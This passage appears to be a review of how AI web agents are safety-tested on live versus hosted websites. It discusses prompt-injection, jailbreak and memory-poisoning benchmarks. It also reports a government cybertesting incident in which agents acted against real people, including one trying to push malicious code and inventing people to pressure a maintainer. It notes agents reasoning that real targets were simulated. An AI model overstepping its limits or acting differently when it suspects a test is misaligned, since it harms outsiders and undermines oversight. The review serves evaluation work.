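| Model | Attack | Six hosted sites | Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Jailbreak | 40% | 20% | 40% |
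| | Direct injection | 53% | 60% | 40% |
| GLM-4.5V | Jailbreak | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| | Direct injection | 47% | 40% | 80% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Jailbreak | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| | Direct injection | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that the threats in their benchmark carry over to live websites. The check supports this for harmful instructions from a user, but the model receives those instructions in the same words on any site, so they were likely to remain harmful on Amazon. The check didn't include pop-ups, adverts or hidden instructions, which depend on the page around them.

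There are also too few trials to compare hosted and live rates. Ying and colleagues report 20 trials per setting, yet all the published live rates are multiples of 20%. Twenty independent trials would normally produce some rates like 35% or 55%, so each figure may come from only five trials. For a rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81% with 20 trials and from about 15% to 95% with five.

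Incomplete attacks are also harder to explain on live sites than on hosted ones. On Wikipedia, GPT-5 took unsafe actions in 80% of the jailbreak trials but completed the attacker's goal in only 20%. The model may have stopped itself, or the site may have blocked it or lacked a function that the attack needed. Researchers can find out which by reading a hosted site's records, but Wikipedia's operators and Amazon have no reason to share theirs.

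### A real airline and a fake bank

*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by dividing each test between real and hosted pages. It studies attacks that plant misleading entries in an agent's memory, a store of past observations that the agent consults as it works. The tests check whether the agent then abandons the user's task for a harmful one.

The user's tasks take place on public websites, such as airline, shopping and job-search sites. The harmful side goals lead only to pages on the researchers' own computer, including a bank with pretend money, a profile with an invented secret, and a file manager with placeholder files. If the agent makes a transfer, the local server records it and nobody loses anything.

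The local pages never change, so the check for a successful attack stays valid even when the airline redesigns its site. But the harmful half of the test is less realistic, because a real bank would require a login and probably a second confirmation, and an agent might notice the fake bank's unusual address. The test is therefore good evidence that an agent will try to make an unauthorised transfer, but weak evidence that it would get past a real bank's controls.

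Zhang and colleagues also publish both attack success rates, along with an exposure rate. For them, exposure means that the agent retrieved at least one of the planted memories. It was above 90% in nearly every setting, so the two attack rates are usually close. The exception is an agent that uses GPT-5.4 with a common design called ReAct, in a test that tries to make it leak private data:

| Agent design with GPT-5.4 | Exposure rate | Success after exposure | Success over all attempts |
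|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 99.5% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| LiteWebAgent | 98.9% | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| ReAct | 53.6% | 42.1% | 22.5% |

In nearly half of the attempts, the attack never reached the ReAct agent, so the last column doesn't show that the agent resisted more than three quarters of the attacks. Exposure explains only part of the difference, because the ReAct agent also obeyed far fewer of the attacks that did reach it.

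The same arithmetic shows why defences are easier to compare on hosted pages. Against one version of the attack, written safety rules lowered the attack success rate of the ReAct agent running on a small Qwen model from 80.2% to 76.0%, and a separate safety classifier lowered it to 50.7%. If exposure had fallen from 97.3% to about 92.3% between two tests, the rate would have dropped to 76.0% without any defence. Site drift could therefore easily produce a drop as large as the one from the safety rules, though not the much larger one from the classifier.

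The results from the public-site half of the test are noisy. Before planting any attack, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each agent completed the user's task, separately for each of the four side goals. The ReAct agent's rate ranged from 29% to 47%, which matches 5 to 8 completed tasks out of 17. Changing websites, chance and differences between the task sets could all contribute to this variation. One agent completed more tasks after the attack (7) than before it (4). The claim that the attack leaves ordinary work mostly intact therefore rests on very few tasks.

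### Real accounts with a fixed starting point

Safety also depends on whether an agent can carry out a user's security choices. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 28 live websites, with tasks such as turning off marketing cookies, making a profile private and signing out old sessions. It includes no attacks. Site drift makes agents look less safe in this kind of test, because an agent that can't find a relocated privacy setting fails the task.

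Most of the tasks need an account, and changes made by one agent remain in the account for the next. If one agent turns off email notifications, the next will find them already off. Ramesh and colleagues therefore built a browser extension that records how a person reaches and changes a setting. Before each run, a program replays the recording and puts the setting in the required state. This is similar to resetting a sandbox, but it resets only the settings that matter to the task.

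The starting settings had a large effect on scores. Each agent attempted each of 62 tasks twice, once with the relevant settings on and once with them off. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 41 tasks (66%) when the settings started on and 30 (48%) when they started off. Most of the tasks asked the agent to turn something off, so when it was already off, the correct response was often to leave it alone, but agents tended to click anyway. Without the reset, an agent could have scored 18 points lower because an earlier agent had already turned the settings off.

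The reset also depends on the live site. During the study, Steam renamed part of its cookie settings from "Cookies and Browsing" to "Data and Browsing", and changes like this can break a recording. Making and testing a new recording takes about two minutes. That is manageable for 28 sites, but someone has to keep replacing broken recordings for as long as the benchmark is in use. Cookie notices also vary by country because of different privacy laws.

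Other researchers can't reuse the original accounts. For ethical reasons, Ramesh and colleagues ask them to create their own, and supply instructions for doing so. Agents can also become unavailable, which hosting every website wouldn't prevent. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 82.5%, when agents had to find the settings themselves, but Google withdrew it before the team ran its repeated trials, so the team used Gemini 3.1 Pro for those instead.

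The live sites revealed behaviour that a simplified copy might have missed. When asked to sign out of Pinterest, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the account. A researcher building a copy of Pinterest for this task could easily leave out the deactivation button. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to make a Duolingo profile private, but pop-ups interrupted it and it completed a beginner's French lesson. Real pages have many such distractions and irreversible options, which is the best argument for testing on them.

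Using invented accounts limited the damage, since no real person lost a Pinterest page. But the team registered them with made-up personal details and used software to solve CAPTCHAs and avoid bot detection, which some of the sites' owners might well have refused to allow.

### Mythos 5 and a real software project

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, made the possible harm to outsiders much clearer. The test measured hacking skills rather than everyday browsing, and agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. They had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

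According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

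AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm, but it admits that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and the outcome depended on people being alert. One of those people was the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a safety test but had to stop it. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI didn't notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then ended the runs within about an hour.

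The nine runs out of 43 are hard to interpret as a rate. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, which may have encouraged it to look for forbidden ones. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This was a form of site drift caused by the test itself. Using a hosted site and resetting the site between runs would have prevented it.

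### Replaying the incident in a simulation

AISI and Anthropic both published investigations in October 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation, where they could repeat it and vary the details without involving outsiders.

Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to a summary of the work by AISI (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the attack rate.

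Mythos 5 concluded that its targets were simulated even though it had real internet access. The rest of the task may have given it that idea, since searching a practice network for a hidden piece of data is an obvious exercise, and a real website can't make an artificial task look genuine. These results complicate a common argument for live tests, which is that real websites remove the signs of a test. Researchers want to remove those signs because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test.

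A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better because it expects to be checked, or worse because it expects nobody to be harmed. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More replays of the same kind may not settle this, because a model can recognise those as tests too.

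Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The replays support this advice. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed nobody real was involved, telling it otherwise should have made a difference.

Hosted tests can also look realistic to a model without using the public internet. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks for AI agents that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from records of real use. The result dates from April 2026, so newer models may be better at noticing the difference.

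Testers have also made the opposite mistake of treating a live connection as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests as simulations, and Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. A test can therefore endanger outsiders even if everyone involved believes that the sites are hosted, so researchers need to block internet access and confirm that the block works.

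### Planting text on someone else's page

A live test of prompt injection can affect strangers even when the agent being tested behaves well. If a researcher posts a hidden instruction in a product review on a real shop's site, customers' agents may read it before the shop removes it. Neither the shop nor its customers have agreed to take part in the test.

Removal is also what everyone should want. After the July incident, GitHub and AISI worked together to delete what the agents had left on GitHub's platform. Spam filters and moderators are part of the real web's defences, so a hosted forum without them may exaggerate how often an agent would meet planted text. But if moderators delete the text halfway through a live test, all the remaining attempts count as resisted unless the researchers track whether the agent saw it. The result might then depend more on how fast the moderators acted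 than on how cautious the agent was.

Researchers can include these defences most directly by working with the website's owner, who can consent to the test, restrict the planted text to test accounts and share the site's records. Most researchers won't get this help from Amazon, but they can publish an attack on their own website and send only their own agent there. This protects other people's pages, although the site will lack the traffic, reputation and moderation of a real shop.

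Testers can also change a real page only inside the test browser. Kara and colleagues already use a tool between the agent and the website to simulate network failures, and a similar tool could insert harmless test instructions into a product page as it loads. The agent would still see the shop's real menus and adverts, and the page wouldn't change for other visitors. For attacks meant to make the agent buy or delete something, the tool would also have to redirect the final step to a local page, as Zhang and colleagues do, so that the agent couldn't place a real order if the attack succeeded.

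AISI now requires each evaluation to justify internet access. It is also adding detailed network controls and monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. A web-agent test could similarly allow only a short list of sites and block purchases, messages and posts outside the test accounts. These restrictions would make the test somewhat less realistic, since an agent that tried to contact a stranger would get an error. The log would still record the attempt, which is usually what the researchers want to know.
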